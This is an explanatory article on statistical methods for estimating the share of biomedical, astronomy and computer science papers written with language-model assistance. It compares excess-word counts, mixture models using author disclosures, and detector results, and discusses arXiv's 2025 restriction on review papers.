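A gap of 5.2 points means about 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts contain "potential" but would not have if the old trend had continued. If language models are the reason, at least 5.2% of abstracts were written or edited with one. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the gap excludes AI-assisted abstracts that lack the word and those that would have contained it anyway.

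Counting abstracts that contain any word from a set picks up more AI-assisted abstracts than counting those that contain a single word. Kobak and colleagues built two sets with no words in common. One held 291 style words that each occur in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and it had a gap of 13.6 points. The other had a gap of 13.4 points and held ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", picked by hand to make the gap as large as possible. Picking words for their large gaps can exaggerate the result, but chance errors are tiny with over a million abstracts a year, and the two sets give similar results.

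The average, 13.5%, is the paper's lower bound for 2024, or at least 200,000 papers a year. For comparison, the words "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" together had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

The team already suspected that the real figure was much higher. For computational papers from China, the lower bound was 41%. They argued that figures from such groups might be closer to the true rate for biomedicine as a whole, because authors in those groups may simply have left more of the model's wording in place.

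### From a lower bound to an estimate

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, which Lena Holzwarth wrote with González-Márquez and Kobak in 2026, goes beyond the simple gap. Let β be the share of texts that are AI-assisted, *h* the no-AI rate of a word, *a* the fraction of AI-assisted texts that contain it, and *q* the fraction of all texts that contain it. Then

*q* = (1 − β)*h* + β*a*.

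This is the equation for a detector's raw flagged share, with *h* as the false positive rate and *a* as the sensitivity, so the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

β = (*q* − *h*) / (*a* − *h*).

The trend before ChatGPT supplies a value for *h*, but nobody can observe *a* without knowing which texts are AI-assisted. Setting it to 1, its maximum, makes the result as small as possible, so

β ≥ (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*) ≥ *q* − *h*.

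The last expression is the old frequency gap. For "these", the gap was 17 percentage points and the tighter bound was 25%. The tighter bound is still loose, because no model puts "these" in every abstract. The paper's final estimate for abstracts from December 2025 is 68%, which would mean that 58% of AI-assisted abstracts contain the word.

Pooling many words brings *a* closer to 1. To see the effect, imagine a collection in which half the abstracts are AI-assisted, and in which each marker word occurs in 2% of human abstracts and 8% of AI-assisted ones, independently of the others:

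| Words in the set | Human abstracts with at least one | AI-assisted abstracts with at least one | Old gap | New bound | New bound if the projected no-AI rate is one point too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 3.0 points | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 81.1% | 23.9 points | 35.9% | 36.8% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 98.5% | 17.4 points | 47.9% | 49.3% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 100.0% | 6.6 points | 49.9% | 53.4% |
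| 200 | 98.2% | 100.0% | 0.9 points | 50.0% | 68.1% |

As more marker words are added, the old gap peaks at about 24 points and then shrinks, because nearly every human abstract ends up containing one too. The new bound keeps rising towards the true 50%. With 100 marker words, practically all abstracts that contain none are human. Without AI, 13.3% of abstracts would contain no marker words. Only 6.6% contain none, so half must be AI-assisted.

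The last column shows the drawback of a large set. With 200 words, the estimate depends entirely on the 0.9% of abstracts that still contain no marker word, so a small error in the projection ruins it.

Holzwarth and colleagues ordered the 379 words by frequency and tried 19 cut-offs, each time pooling all the words rarer than the cut-off. They discarded any cut-off whose result had a standard error above 2.5 percentage points or whose projected no-AI rate was 99.9% or more, then took the highest remaining bound. Common words are needed for a high bound. The 200 rarest words together give a bound of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, which is lower than the bound from the word "these" alone.

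They treat this highest bound as an estimate of the share because, at the best cut-off, nearly all texts contain a marker word, which suggests that nearly all AI-assisted texts do. But the bound is close to the true share only if AI-assisted texts lack marker words much less often than human texts do. Otherwise the estimate is too low. For example, if 98% of AI-assisted texts and 90% of human texts contain a marker word, the bound is only four fifths of the true share.

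### Does taking the maximum inflate the result?

Choosing the highest of several noisy figures has the opposite effect. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* notes that this maximum is biased upward even when there is no AI text, because some figures will be above zero by chance. If the bounds from all 19 cut-offs had the same true value and independent errors, each with a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest would be about 4.6 points too high on average. The actual bias should be much smaller, because the word sets overlap and so share much of their error, and because many cut-offs give bounds far below the highest.

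A simulation by Holzwarth's team supports this. They simulated 100,000 texts from before AI and 100,000 from after it, using 500 marker words that were each 1.5 to 6 times as common in AI-assisted texts. As they varied the true share of AI-assisted texts from 0% to 100%, the estimate always stayed within two percentage points of the true share, while the largest simple gap fell far below it.

But the artificial texts satisfy the method's assumptions by construction: marker words occur independently of one another, human writing habits never change, and every AI-assisted text draws on the same raised word rates. The simulation shows that the arithmetic works and that taking the maximum does little harm in ideal conditions. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) points out that, with real papers, the estimate is unbiased only if the straight-line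 projection is correct.

The Korean study tested the word selection on texts from before ChatGPT, where the largest false gap for any single word ranged from 0.7 to 6.3 points. The 6.3-point gap occurred when the projection ran four years ahead from only two years of data. Requiring a word to be at least 1.5 times as frequent as projected reduced the false gaps to 2.2 points or less. The study then chose words in half of the journals and measured them in the other half. The single-word gap for 2026 was 16.3 points, compared with 16.1 for all journals together, so choosing and measuring words in the same journals had not inflated the result.

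With the same kind of safeguards, Holzwarth's estimator gives 41.9% for Korean abstracts in 2025 and 72.1% in 2026, while the simple gap for pooled words gives 20.6% and 33.0%. The new method roughly doubles the figure in Korean too, and word selection does not seem to be the reason.

### From 13.5% to 31%

The new estimate for biomedical abstracts published in 2024 is 31%; the same group had earlier reported at least 13.5%. Kobak at first thought the team had made a mistake, according to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily.

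The two figures are consistent because the simple gap equals the share multiplied by the difference between *a* and *h*. If 31% of abstracts are AI-assisted and the word set occurs in, say, 84% of them (*a*) but only 40% of human abstracts (*h*), the gap is 0.31 × 44 points, or about 13.6 points. The reported number can therefore more than double without any difference in how authors behave.

The collections also differ. The later study uses PubMed Central, an archive of full papers, and keeps only open-access papers with introduction, methods, results and discussion sections. It also projects from five earlier years rather than two. These changes may account for some of the difference, but the simple gap is well below the new estimate in both the simulation and the Korean results.

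*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) counted papers from all disciplines whose full text contained at least two of eight marker words. It found a surplus of about 730,000 such papers in 2024, or just over 12% of the world's output, so searching full papers does not by itself produce high figures. The proportion of papers containing colour words, the study's control, did not change significantly. The surplus is also a simple gap between observed and expected counts, and it leaves out AI-assisted papers that contain fewer than two of the eight words, as well as those that would have contained at least two anyway.

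### Whole papers and short extracts

Among the 1,194,287 papers in the later study, the estimated share written with AI assistance was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The estimate for December 2025 alone was 89%.

The unit of counting here is a whole paper, with a median length of 5,156 words. A long text gives its authors more occasions to use a model, and gives the model more occasions to use a marker word. A single AI-edited paragraph can be enough. To compare sections fairly, the researchers also cut one random extract of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, from each:

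| Part of the paper | Median length in words | Share in December 2025, whole part | Share in December 2025, 255-word extracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 595 | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 1,852 | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 5,156 | 89% | 40% |

The estimate for the same papers is 89% or 40%, depending on how much of each paper the researchers examined. An extract counts as AI-assisted even if a model changed only part of it, so even the 40% figure doesn't measure the percentage of words that a model wrote.

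A median-length paper contains about 20 such extracts. If each extract independently had a 10% chance of being written with AI assistance, 88% of papers would contain at least one AI-assisted extract, although 90% of the text would be untouched. The 40% figure shows that actual use is heavier. If both estimates are correct, a typical AI-assisted paper has signs of AI in just under half of its extracts.

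Holzwarth and colleagues conclude that researchers are about twice as likely to use a model for a paragraph of the discussion as for a paragraph of the methods. This is plausible, since a discussion involves more argument and less routine description, but the word counts can't fully establish it. A model polishing a list of reagents and temperatures is unlikely to add "crucial" or "insights", so AI-assisted methods text may often contain no marker word. The formula would then underestimate the share for methods, and the true difference could be smaller than 68% against 32%.

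### South Korea and the United Kingdom

The estimates for 2025 range from 85% of papers whose first author works in South Korea to 28% in the UK. China is at 82%, Germany at 53% and the United States at 39%. For all mainly English-speaking countries together the figure is 37%, and for the rest of the world 72%. (For these comparisons the researchers used one fixed set of 251 words everywhere. It gives 68% for all papers, lower than the main estimate of 77%, so some of the national figures are probably too low.)

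The South Korean estimate is much better supported than the British one. The share of South Korean papers without any marker word fell from 28% in 2022 to 4% in 2025. In the UK it fell only from 9% to 5%, because British authors were already using many of these words in 2022. A small error in the projected no-AI rate therefore matters far more for the UK. Judging from the rounded figures, assuming that the no-AI rate stayed at its 2022 level rather than rising would have increased the British estimate from 28% to about 44%. The British estimate also has a larger standard error, 7 percentage points compared with 2 for South Korea.

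Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers might use language models just as often as other authors, but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. The method would then miss more AI use in the UK than in South Korea. The difference between the two countries is too big to dismiss, but it doesn't show that AI use is three times as common in South Korea.

### Comparison with surveys

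Surveys can be used to check these estimates without relying on vocabulary. When the publisher Wiley surveyed researchers in July and August 2025, 71% said they used language models for help with writing. Holzwarth and colleagues say this agrees well with their estimates and add that some people probably under-report their use.

The agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a survey counts people while the estimate counts papers. A paper with six authors is AI-assisted even if only one of them used a model, which pushes the share of papers above the share of users. But people who use a model may not use it for every paper, which lowers the share of papers. The Wiley result also comes from at most 557 people, not all of them academics.

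Surveys from the first half of 2024 differ so much that almost any estimate would agree with one of them. In one survey of 5,229 researchers, listed by Holzwarth's team, 28% had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. In another survey, of 1,043 researchers, 40% had used one for help with translation. In a third, of 226 medical researchers, 8% had used one for writing.

Disclosures in papers give much lower numbers. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, found that authors acknowledged using a language model in 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before journal review). Preprints differ from published biomedical papers, but a gap this large suggests that many authors do not disclose their use.

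Detectors also find less AI text than the excess-word method does. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, describes a study in which NTU researcher Richard She ran the Pangram detector on thousands of biomedical papers. It labelled at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the papers from 2025, while the excess-word estimate for that year is 77%. The samples differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Pangram labels a passage only if it reads as AI-written throughout, whereas a few changed words in each of many papers are enough to raise the word counts. The 12.4% is more useful to an editor worried about papers largely written by a model, although it isn't corrected for the detector's errors and misses some of those papers.

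### Language repair and ghostwriting

Like the other methods, excess-word counting cannot distinguish a paper whose English was corrected by a model from one the model wrote from a list of results. Andrew Gray of University College London, who wrote the eight-word study, told China Science Daily that this makes it hard for journals to pick out low-quality generated papers.

Word counts can provide some information about how people used AI if researchers make the assumptions about models and prompts that Kobak's method avoids. In the Korean study, researchers had several models edit or write abstracts and counted how many contained the verb 시사하다 ("suggest"), which occurred in 22% of a sample of real abstracts from 2026. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models only polished old abstracts, the verb appeared in 11% and 16% of them, respectively. When the models rewrote the same abstracts as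 if they were rough drafts, it appeared in 23% and 27%, and when they wrote abstracts from titles alone, it appeared in 27% and 41%. Even if every Korean author had asked for only light polishing, the verb would not have become as common as it is.

This is decent evidence that many Korean authors ask for more than corrections, but the tested prompts clearly do not explain everything. The word for "structural" rose to 15% of real abstracts, but no model used it in more than 6% of its abstracts under any instruction. Either authors use models in ways the study did not test, or they have adopted the word themselves.

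The distinction between repairing prose and ghostwriting it matters a great deal for authors who are not native speakers of English. In a paper in *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large collections of preprints and found that language models lower barriers for these authors, and that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of a paper's quality. An editor can't reliably judge how careful the work is from either fluent prose or marker words.

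The 2025 estimates imply that a ban on all AI-assisted text would affect 72% of papers from countries where English is not the main language, compared with 37% of papers from countries where it is. Many authors in the first group may have used AI only for editing that a colleague or paid language editor would otherwise have done. A journal concerned about invented data or unread references has to check the data and references, because neither a high share of AI-assisted papers from a country nor the word "crucial" in a manuscript is evidence of either problem.

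## Astronomy papers, 2015–2026: what writing would look like without AI

The biomedical estimates depend on the no-AI rate, which is how often marker words would appear today if nobody used language models. Any collection of papers since November 2022 may contain AI-assisted text, so researchers can no longer measure this rate and have to model it.

Saad and Ting's September 2026 study, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, focuses on this problem. They counted marker words in the full text of 207,111 astronomy papers posted on arXiv between 2015 and mid-2026, then estimated the AI-assisted share under three assumptions about how often those words would appear without AI. For 2025, the estimates range from 54% to about 80%.

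### What earlier word counts leave out

Most excess-word counts record only whether a text contains a marker word. This loses little information in an abstract, but in a full paper it matters how often the word appears. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted the phrase "rather than", which recent models overuse. It occurs in 187 of 200 language-processing papers from 2026 and in all 200 papers that OpenAI's GPT-6-sol wrote from the same titles and abstracts, so checking only for its presence hardly separates the two groups. But the phrase appears 2.24 times per 1,000 words in the model's papers and 1.06 times in the real ones.

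A yes-or-no count can also make longer papers look AI-assisted. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 tokens (roughly, words) in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. If authors in both years use a word once per 5,000 tokens on average, it will appear at least once in 59% of papers of the 2015 length and 72% of papers of the 2025 length.

Saad and Ting also object that earlier studies use a single no-AI rate for a whole collection in a given year. Subfields differ in vocabulary and grow at different speeds, so a word can become more common even if no author changes how they write. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* gives a standard error for its projected rate, but this only reflects how well a straight line fits the years 2018 to 2022 and doesn't account for whether the trend continued afterwards.

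Finally, they object that earlier methods assume the strength of the AI trace stays fixed. Suppose 40% of papers are AI-assisted and use marker words 3.5 times as often as human papers do. The average rate is then twice the human rate. Two years later, 80% of papers are AI-assisted but use the words only 1.5 times as often as human papers, so the average falls to 1.4 times the human rate. An analyst who still assumed a factor of 3.5 would conclude that the AI-assisted share had fallen from 40% to 16%, although it had doubled.

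### A count with a hidden yes or no

Saad and Ting count every occurrence of 38 marker words, which they took from studies of biomedical and computer science writing. In simplified notation, the number of occurrences they expect in a paper without AI is

*m* = *L* × exp(*c* + *s* + *g*(*t*)).

Here *L* is the paper's length in tokens, and the exponential is the no-AI rate per token. This rate combines a general level *c*, an adjustment *s* for the paper's subject (one of eight classes, such as cosmology or instruments), and a drift *g*(*t*) with date *t*. In an AI-assisted paper the expected number is *D* × *m*, where *D* is the strength of the trace. *D* can vary by quarter and by subject.

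Real papers scatter around these expectations. The model describes the scatter with the negative binomial distribution, which suits counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. Write NB(*k*; *m*, φ) for the probability of finding *k* marker words when the expected number is *m* and φ sets the amount of extra scatter. If π is the AI-assisted share among papers of this subject and date, the probability of finding *k* marker words in a paper is

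(1 − π) × NB(*k*; *m*, φ₀) + π × NB(*k*; *D* × *m*, φ₁),

with φ₀ for human papers and φ₁ for AI-assisted ones. Whether a particular paper is AI-assisted is a hidden yes or no. The formula adds up both possibilities, each weighted by its probability, so nobody has to decide between them.

For example, suppose a paper would contain 4 marker words on average without AI and 10 with it, half of all such papers are AI-assisted, and this one contains 7. Ignoring the extra scatter, the chance of exactly 7 marker words is about 6% without AI and 9% with it, so the formula gives an overall chance of 7.5%. The paper therefore has a 60% chance of being AI-assisted. Saad and Ting use these single-paper probabilities only within the calculation and do not publish them.

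The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates separate values for each subject but pulls them towards a common average. This prevents a handful of odd papers from giving a small subfield an extreme estimate. The model estimates the no-AI rate, its differences between subjects and its scatter from about 106,000 pre-2020 papers, which it treats as written entirely by humans.

### What 392 disclosures add

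Marker counts alone cannot show both how many papers were written with AI and how strongly AI changed the wording of each. If marker words are 30% more frequent than they would be without AI, 10% of papers may use them four times as often as normal, or 30% twice as often, or 60% one and a half times as often. The spread of counts across papers should in principle help distinguish these cases, but human-written papers vary so much that a mixture model will find two groups in almost any collection.

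Saad and Ting get around this with 392 papers whose authors disclose that they used a language model. These papers are known to be AI-assisted, so their marker counts show how strong the trace is. If ρ is the probability that an author who used AI says so, the probability that a paper has *k* marker words and discloses AI use is

π × ρ × NB(*k*; *D* × *m*, φ₁),

and the probability that it has *k* marker words and discloses nothing is

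(1 − π) × NB(*k*; *m*, φ₀) + π × (1 − ρ) × NB(*k*; *D* × *m*, φ₁).

Under the second formula, a paper that doesn't disclose AI use may have been written with or without AI. In machine learning, this is the problem of positive and unlabeled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) illustrates it with medical records, where a record that doesn't list diabetes may belong to a patient without the disease or to one who hasn't been diagnosed.

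The number of disclosures isn't enough to estimate the share of papers written with AI. In 2025, 0.81% of astronomy papers disclosed AI use, which is consistent with a share of 54% if 1.5% of AI users disclose it, or 8% if 10% do. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that missing labels can mean either few positive cases or rare labelling, and that telling these apart requires further assumptions. Here, the evidence for doing so comes from the words in the disclosed papers.

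Using that evidence means assuming that authors who use AI use marker words equally often whether or not they disclose it. Nobody can test this, because nobody knows which of the authors who disclosed nothing used AI. If disclosing authors use marker words twice as often as other authors who use AI, the 2025 estimate rises by 22 percentage points, because it would take more undisclosed AI-assisted papers to produce the same word counts. If they use the words half as often, the estimate falls by 4 points.

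The first of these errors seems more likely. Bekker and Davis describe many applications in which positive cases that look like negative ones are less likely to get a label, just as mild illnesses are less likely to get a diagnosis. An author who had a model fix two sentences may not think it worth disclosing, which would make 54% too low. But almost all the disclosures mention only grammar, clarity or language editing, and authors who had a model write whole sections without disclosing it could leave a stronger trace.

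Saad and Ting calculate that about 66 papers in 2025 carried an AI trace for every one that disclosed AI use. They checked 150 papers classed as silent, found no missed disclosures, and conclude that their search misses fewer than 2% of disclosures. But if the 150 were a random sample of silent papers, up to 2% of all silent papers could still contain a disclosure, which is more than the 0.81% they found. The ratio could then be nearer 20 to one, though most AI users would still be silent.

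### Three versions of the missing years

Saad and Ting continue the drift *g*(*t*) from 2020 in three ways:

- The linear version extends the trend from before 2020: *g*(*t*) = *g*(2020) + κ × (*t* − 2020), where κ is the earlier yearly change.
- The frozen version keeps the 2020 level: *g*(*t*) = *g*(2020).
- The tracked version adds to the 2020 level whatever drift they measure in neutral words, which language models have no reason to favour.

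Marker words were already becoming more common before 2020. The linear version attributes part of the later rise to that trend, so it gives the lowest AI share for 2025, 54%. The frozen version attributes the whole rise to AI and gives the highest, about 80%. The tracked version falls in between. Saad and Ting use the linear estimate as their main result, with a statistical error of ±8 points and a further error of +26 and −0 points from the choice of background.

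Under the same version, the share was 20% in 2024 and 87% in the first half of 2026. In 2025 it ranged from 44% for papers on instruments to 65% for cosmology. Dropping the requirement that AI use never falls from one quarter to the next changes the overall 2025 estimate only slightly, to 53%, and that estimate was at least 36% in every check.

The "−0" means only that neither of the other two versions gives a lower share. The true share could still be lower if the no-AI rate rose faster than a straight line. There is some evidence of such a rise in another field. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction. They searched paper titles for 15 verbs that other researchers associate with AI. In a typical year between 1990 and 2018, 1.6% of titles contained one. The figure was already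 6.0% in 2021, three years before the first conference whose authors could have used ChatGPT, and it reached 11.4% in 2024. Fitting a line to the years before 2020 would have wrongly attributed the early part of that rise to AI.

Other checks are more reassuring. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) fitted straight lines to word frequencies in arXiv abstracts up to 2021, and the lines predicted the frequencies in the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, projections onto years before ChatGPT produced false signals of at most 2.9 points for sets of marker words, compared with a signal of 33 points in 2026. But the longest of these tests covered only four years, and a line fitted to data from before 2020 has to be extended to 2026.

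The journal editor telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, objects that language was changing long before AI, and asks for a comparison of 2006–2010 with 2011–2015. The linear version allows for earlier change, so the objection applies mainly to the frozen version. Astarita, Kruk and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Utilisation of ChatGPT in Scientific Publications in Astronomy*, had already made a similar comparison. They searched about a million astronomy records for 100 words that ChatGPT uses unusually often and 100 random words. The frequencies of the ChatGPT words in 2024 differed significantly from those in every year before 2023. When they used 2010 as the comparison year, they found no significant difference from any year between 2000 and 2020. Their test could easily miss a modest drift, and they recorded only whether a paper contained a word.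 They did not estimate the share of papers written with AI.

An unusually fast change in human habits could therefore lower the 54% estimate, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole rise. By 2025, marker words were about 2.6 times as frequent per token as expected from the background, while the frequency of neutral words had barely changed.

### Words that should show no AI

Saad and Ting also used neutral words to test the method. They ran the same calculations on astronomy terms such as "galaxy" and "redshift", and on a second list of hedging words, called the null list. A working estimator should find no AI use in either.

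The biomedical estimator fails this test on full astronomy papers. It gives an AI-assisted share of 47% for 2025 from the marker words, 51% from the neutral words and a similar figure from the hedges. Saad and Ting attribute this to papers getting longer, and counting occurrences per token removes most of the false signal. But a straight-line projection should already account for steady lengthening, so either papers began to lengthen faster or the line fitted badly for some other reason. If biomedical papers have lengthened in the same way, the 89% estimate for whole papers in December 2025 is too high. The 40% estimate for 255-word extracts does not have this problem because every extract is the same length.

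Saad and Ting's own model also fails when they remove the disclosed papers. It then assigns 57% of papers to an "AI-assisted" group based on words like "galaxy". With the disclosed papers included, the model has very little signal, because those papers use neutral words only 1.05 to 1.2 times as often as expected. It correctly gives no usable estimate of the share, but that is not the same as correctly estimating zero. The test shows how much the result depends on 392 papers out of 207,111.

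They also added simulated AI use, in known shares, to real papers from before 2020. With disclosures included, the model estimated shares of 15% and above to within about six percentage points on average, even when the AI use left only a weak trace. But they gave the model the true no-AI rate in these simulations, so they did not test its accuracy when that rate is wrong.

Most of their remaining checks use a faster approximation, which gives 67% for 2025 where the full calculation gives 54%, so their results are best compared with 67%. Holding the strength of the trace fixed gives 56%, and recording only whether a marker word appears gives 47%. A new list of 34 words, chosen from astronomy papers of 2023 and 2024, gives 80%, so changing the words moves the estimate by 13 points. The new list did not just pick up chance fluctuations, since 32 of its words were still at least 20% more common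 than expected in 2025 and 2026.

### Why "delve" disappeared

In Saad and Ting's model, the strength of the trace falls from 3.5 times the background in early 2023 to 1.5 times by 2026, while the share of AI-assisted papers keeps rising. They interpret the decline as authors adapting to the words that reveal AI use.

The idea comes from *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025), which tracked word frequencies in 1.3 million arXiv abstracts. "Delve", "intricate" and "realm" became rarer from April 2024, just after researchers had publicly named such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but arouses less suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors began choosing or editing ChatGPT's output to avoid the words known as signs of it. They also show that this is easy to do. When they told GPT-4o mini not to use four such words, it used them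 much less in its revisions, although some remained.

Another possible explanation is that the models changed. Geng and Trotta reject it because the decline started before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That rules out GPT-4o as the initial cause, but not other models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which came out in March. Later evidence suggests that new models played a larger role. Geng, Dong and Poibeau found that newer models have largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate", so authors don't have to remove them. Kosch and colleagues found that in CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and fell back to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23.

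New models also bring new markers. Zamaraeva and colleagues found "rather than" about seven times as often in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. GPT-4o, from 2024, uses the phrase no more often than the 2019 authors did, but GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used it in every paper they wrote. Authors do not seem to remove it, since in papers with several arXiv versions, the latest version uses it slightly more often than the first.

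Both explanations are probably partly right. Embarrassment among authors could explain the sudden decline in spring 2024, and a change of models could explain why "delve" had nearly disappeared by 2026. Either way, an analyst with a fixed word list would underestimate current AI use. At CHI, only 6 of 17 published markers were still at least twice as common in 2026 as before ChatGPT.

Saad and Ting's model reduces this problem because it uses the disclosed papers to measure how strong the trace is in each period. But its list of 38 words comes from studies of earlier models, so a falling *D* may only mean that the list is out of date. The size of the fall is also uncertain. Saad and Ting also report that marker words are about 2.5 times as frequent as the background in the whole 2026 collection, and about 3 times as frequent in disclosed papers. If AI-assisted papers used these words only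 1.5 times as often as human papers, no mixture of the two could average 2.5. The figures must be based on different backgrounds or different definitions of the excess, and the disclosed papers suggest a smaller decline than the drop from 3.5 to 1.5.

People may also pick up AI vocabulary without using a model for the paper itself. Geng and Trotta warned in 2024 that an abstract in "ChatGPT style" may come from an author whose writing changed after using ChatGPT for other things. This would raise the rate of marker words in papers written without AI above any projection from older papers, making the estimated share of AI use too high. Avoiding marker words would lower the estimate. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* says that nobody knows which effect is stronger, and that its projection becomes less reliable every year.

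Saad and Ting conclude that journals cannot enforce rules by looking for a fading trace, and should instead remove the stigma from disclosure. The first point holds even if language models, rather than authors, are causing the trace to fade. A journal would have to keep learning new markers and would still have only weak evidence about any one paper. More disclosure would also improve the estimates, especially if authors who now stay silent about light editing began to report it. Their papers would show how strong the trace is in cases where the model now relies on a guess.

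## arXiv's 2025 restriction on review papers: a rule checked against group estimates

On 31 October 2025, arXiv stopped taking most unpublished review papers and position papers (which argue for an opinion) in computer science. Under the practice announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), a journal or conference must first accept such a paper after peer review. The technology site 404 Media quoted arXiv's complaint that it was receiving "hundreds of review articles every month", that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", and that language models had made them easy to produce. The announcement included no estimate of how many were AI-written.

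In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) collected 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in their titles. The number of these papers rose each year, and their average score from an open AI-text detector jumped after 2022. But Lin and colleagues did not look at any other papers. If AI use was rising just as fast in ordinary research papers, that rise would be a poor reason to single out reviews.

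Elazar and Antoniak made the missing comparison, and they could do so without accusing any author.

### Sorting the papers

They sampled 500 computer science papers a month from arXiv's public records for 2020 to 2025, and used only the titles and abstracts. A contact at arXiv had told them that its first automatic filter also uses only titles and abstracts, before a moderator decides.

Gemma 2, an openly available language model, classified each paper as a review or not. Reviews included position papers, as in arXiv's rule. Elazar and Antoniak tested the model on 140 papers they had labelled by hand. Its published scores imply that it correctly identified 52 of the 57 reviews and misclassified 4 of the 83 other papers as reviews.

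Even four mistakes in 83 can matter here because of the base-rate problem: reviews are rare on arXiv. For 2025, the program labelled only 7.9% of computer science papers as reviews. If it mislabelled ordinary papers as often as in the test, more than half of those "reviews" would be something else. The real error rate is probably much lower, because half of the hand-labelled papers were chosen for containing words like "survey" or "overview", which makes them harder to sort. Still, the program applies the label broadly, implying 16,834 reviews in 2023 and 2024 alone, far more than Lin and colleagues found by title in five years. Mislabelling ordinary papers as reviews makes the two groups look more alike, so it would tend to hide a difference in AI use.

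Elazar and Antoniak then measured AI text in each group in two ways. They ran the mixture method, which infers a share from the adjectives in a collection, on the whole sample. They ran Pangram on 100 papers a month to save money, and counted every label except "Unlikely AI" as AI. (Pangram gave them free credits.)

### AI text from before ChatGPT

The researchers first checked both methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none of them, while the mixture method estimated that 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers contained AI text.

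Grammar tools such as Grammarly existed in those years, but they mostly make small local edits, so Elazar and Antoniak treat the signal as an error in the method. The error probably comes from genre, since someone summarising a whole field has good reason to write "comprehensive" or "crucial".

They corrected each group's estimate for false positives using the Rogan–Gladen formula, with sensitivity set to 100%. For reviews in 2025, which had a false positive rate of 13.1%, this lowers the estimate from 37.6% to (37.6 − 13.1) / (100 − 13.1), or 28.2%.

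| | Reviews | Other papers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture method, 2020–2022 | 13.1% | 1.9% | 11.2 |
| Mixture method, 2023, uncorrected | 24.3% | 8.0% | 16.3 |
| Mixture method, 2023, corrected | 12.9% | 6.2% | 6.7 |
| Mixture method, 2025, uncorrected | 37.6% | 20.4% | 17.2 |
| Mixture method, 2025, corrected | 28.2% | 18.9% | 9.3 |
| Pangram, 2023 | 7.4% | 2.7% | 4.7 |
| Pangram, 2025 | 43.3% | 23.3% | 20.0 |

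(The uncorrected figures for 2023 and 2025 are worked back from the corrected ones.)

Without the control, the mixture method would have made AI text look three times as common in reviews as in other papers in 2023. More than half of that gap existed before ChatGPT. For 2023 to 2025 combined, the corrected shares are 21.4% of reviews and 14.0% of other papers.

### Does a correction from 2022 still hold in 2025?

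The correction assumes that the false signal stayed the same after 2022. Elazar and Antoniak list this assumption as a limitation, and nobody can check it directly because there is no large set of 2025 reviews known to be free of AI.

The control may be a poor match for the reviews of 2025. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, arXiv said that review papers used to be rare and of high quality, so the control covers a smaller and more select group of authors. Human vocabulary may also have changed, and a single average for 2020 to 2022 doesn't show whether the error was growing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* handles this problem more carefully by measuring the false signal separately for each number of years between the baseline and the target year.

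The 2025 gap between reviews and other papers would vanish if the false signal in reviews had risen from 13.1% to about 23% while the false signal in other papers stayed at 1.9%. That rise is large but not absurd. For example, the false signal in reviews could have been 11% in 2020 and 15% in 2022, which is compatible with the average. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 21% by 2025. The corrected share for reviews would then also be about 21%, only two points above the other papers.

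So the mixture estimate alone is fairly weak evidence that reviews contain more AI text. Pangram's result is stronger evidence because it needed no correction. Pangram made no errors on old abstracts, which is unusual; Geng and colleagues gave up on their own classifier because it mislabelled about 20% or more of real arXiv abstracts. Pangram's record may somewhat overstate its accuracy if its training texts included old arXiv abstracts, which anyone can download. But false positives are unlikely to explain the 2025 gap, because Pangram would have to have gone from no errors to wrongly flagging about a quarter of human-written reviews.

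### The same direction, different levels

Both methods give higher estimates for reviews than for other papers, and both show a steep rise. But Pangram's shares are about half the corrected mixture estimates for 2023 and well above them for 2025.

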